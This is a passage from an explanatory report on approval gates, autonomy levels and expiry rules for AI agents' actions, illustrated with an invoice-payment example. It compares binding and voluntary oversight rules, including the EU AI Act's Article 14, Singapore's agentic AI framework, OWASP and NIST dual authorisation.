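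| Accountable person | Head of accounts payable |
| Gate | The budget manager approves payments above €1,000 or without a matching order. A finance officer must also approve those above €10,000. |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | A known supplier's invoice could be false. The daily limit caps the loss from unapproved payments, and staff compare payments with deliveries each week. |
| Review trigger and expiry | One payment to the wrong account returns Spend to L2. A new model reopens the row. The row expires after six months. |

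All five decisions make sense for invoices, which supports Zeltser's argument. The row also lists the agent's right to spend separately from its right to read, so a manager can see where the risk is. However, the row does not enforce these limits, so someone still has to set them in the payment software. Zeltser notes that few products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run.

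The expiry date prevents a temporary permission from becoming permanent by neglect. If nobody renews the row, every level above L2 falls to L2, so a person must approve each action, even reading an invoice. Zeltser intends this inconvenience to prompt the accountable person to review the row. The wait for approval would be tolerable in accounts payable, where an invoice can wait. In a SOC, a row that expired on the night of an attack could delay containment, so the team would need a warning well before the expiry date.

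The classes work less well for screening job applicants, because they are based on an action's effect on the computer system, not on the harm to the applicant. An agent that stores a score has performed a "write", because it can restore the old score in the same system, so ranking a thousand people counts as being as reversible as editing a ticket. A company could add a fairness audit under the review trigger, but nothing about the class would prompt it to do so.

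Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, proposes six autonomy levels and suggests basing them on what the agent can do. Financial transactions might need individual approval at a low level of autonomy and limits on the amount and supplier at a higher one. Neither Reavis nor Zeltser reports testing whether organisations that use such levels make fewer mistakes.

### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

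Some of these controls will become legal requirements in the European Union, but much of the published guidance on approving agents' actions is voluntary. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems, including those that filter job applications | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system |
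| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Yes, for remote biometric identification, with exemptions | From 2 December 2027 | At least two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Published January 2026, revised in May and June | Human approval at important points, such as irreversible actions |
| OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | No | Available now | Narrow permissions for each agent |
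| NIST SP 800-53 | Federal agencies in the US must use the catalogue; most companies may choose | In force | Dual authorisation for the actions an organisation selects |

Many older summaries say the EU AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them, The National Law Review reports. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, one reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies can use to show compliance. By October, the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management.

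*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. It does not require a person to approve every action, so a company could comply without an approval gate on each ranking. A recruiter who approves every ranking unread would not provide the oversight the article describes.

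The duty depends on what the system is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes analysing and filtering job applications but not paying ordinary supplier invoices. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification, so adding a human approver does not take a screening agent off the list. The Commission exempts some narrow tasks, such as scheduling interviews and checking a licence against an official register, and these broadly match the actions that the sample table lets an agent take alone.

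The two-person rule in Article 14(5) is close to dual control. It covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is stricter than NIST's AC-3(2), which requires two approvals but not separate checks.

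According to the Act's explanation of this rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. As with double-checking in hospitals, such a log could show two confirmations even if one person had copied the other. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those exemptions could cover many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

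Singapore's framework deals more directly with agents. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. It also advises organisations to audit whether oversight still works, including by monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. A very fast approver may not be reading the requests.

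Conventus Law describes the framework as an addition to Singapore's existing non-binding guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. This could change. In October 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported that the government was reviewing its safeguards, and *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (CNA, 2026) reported that it was considering stronger ones for high-risk uses.
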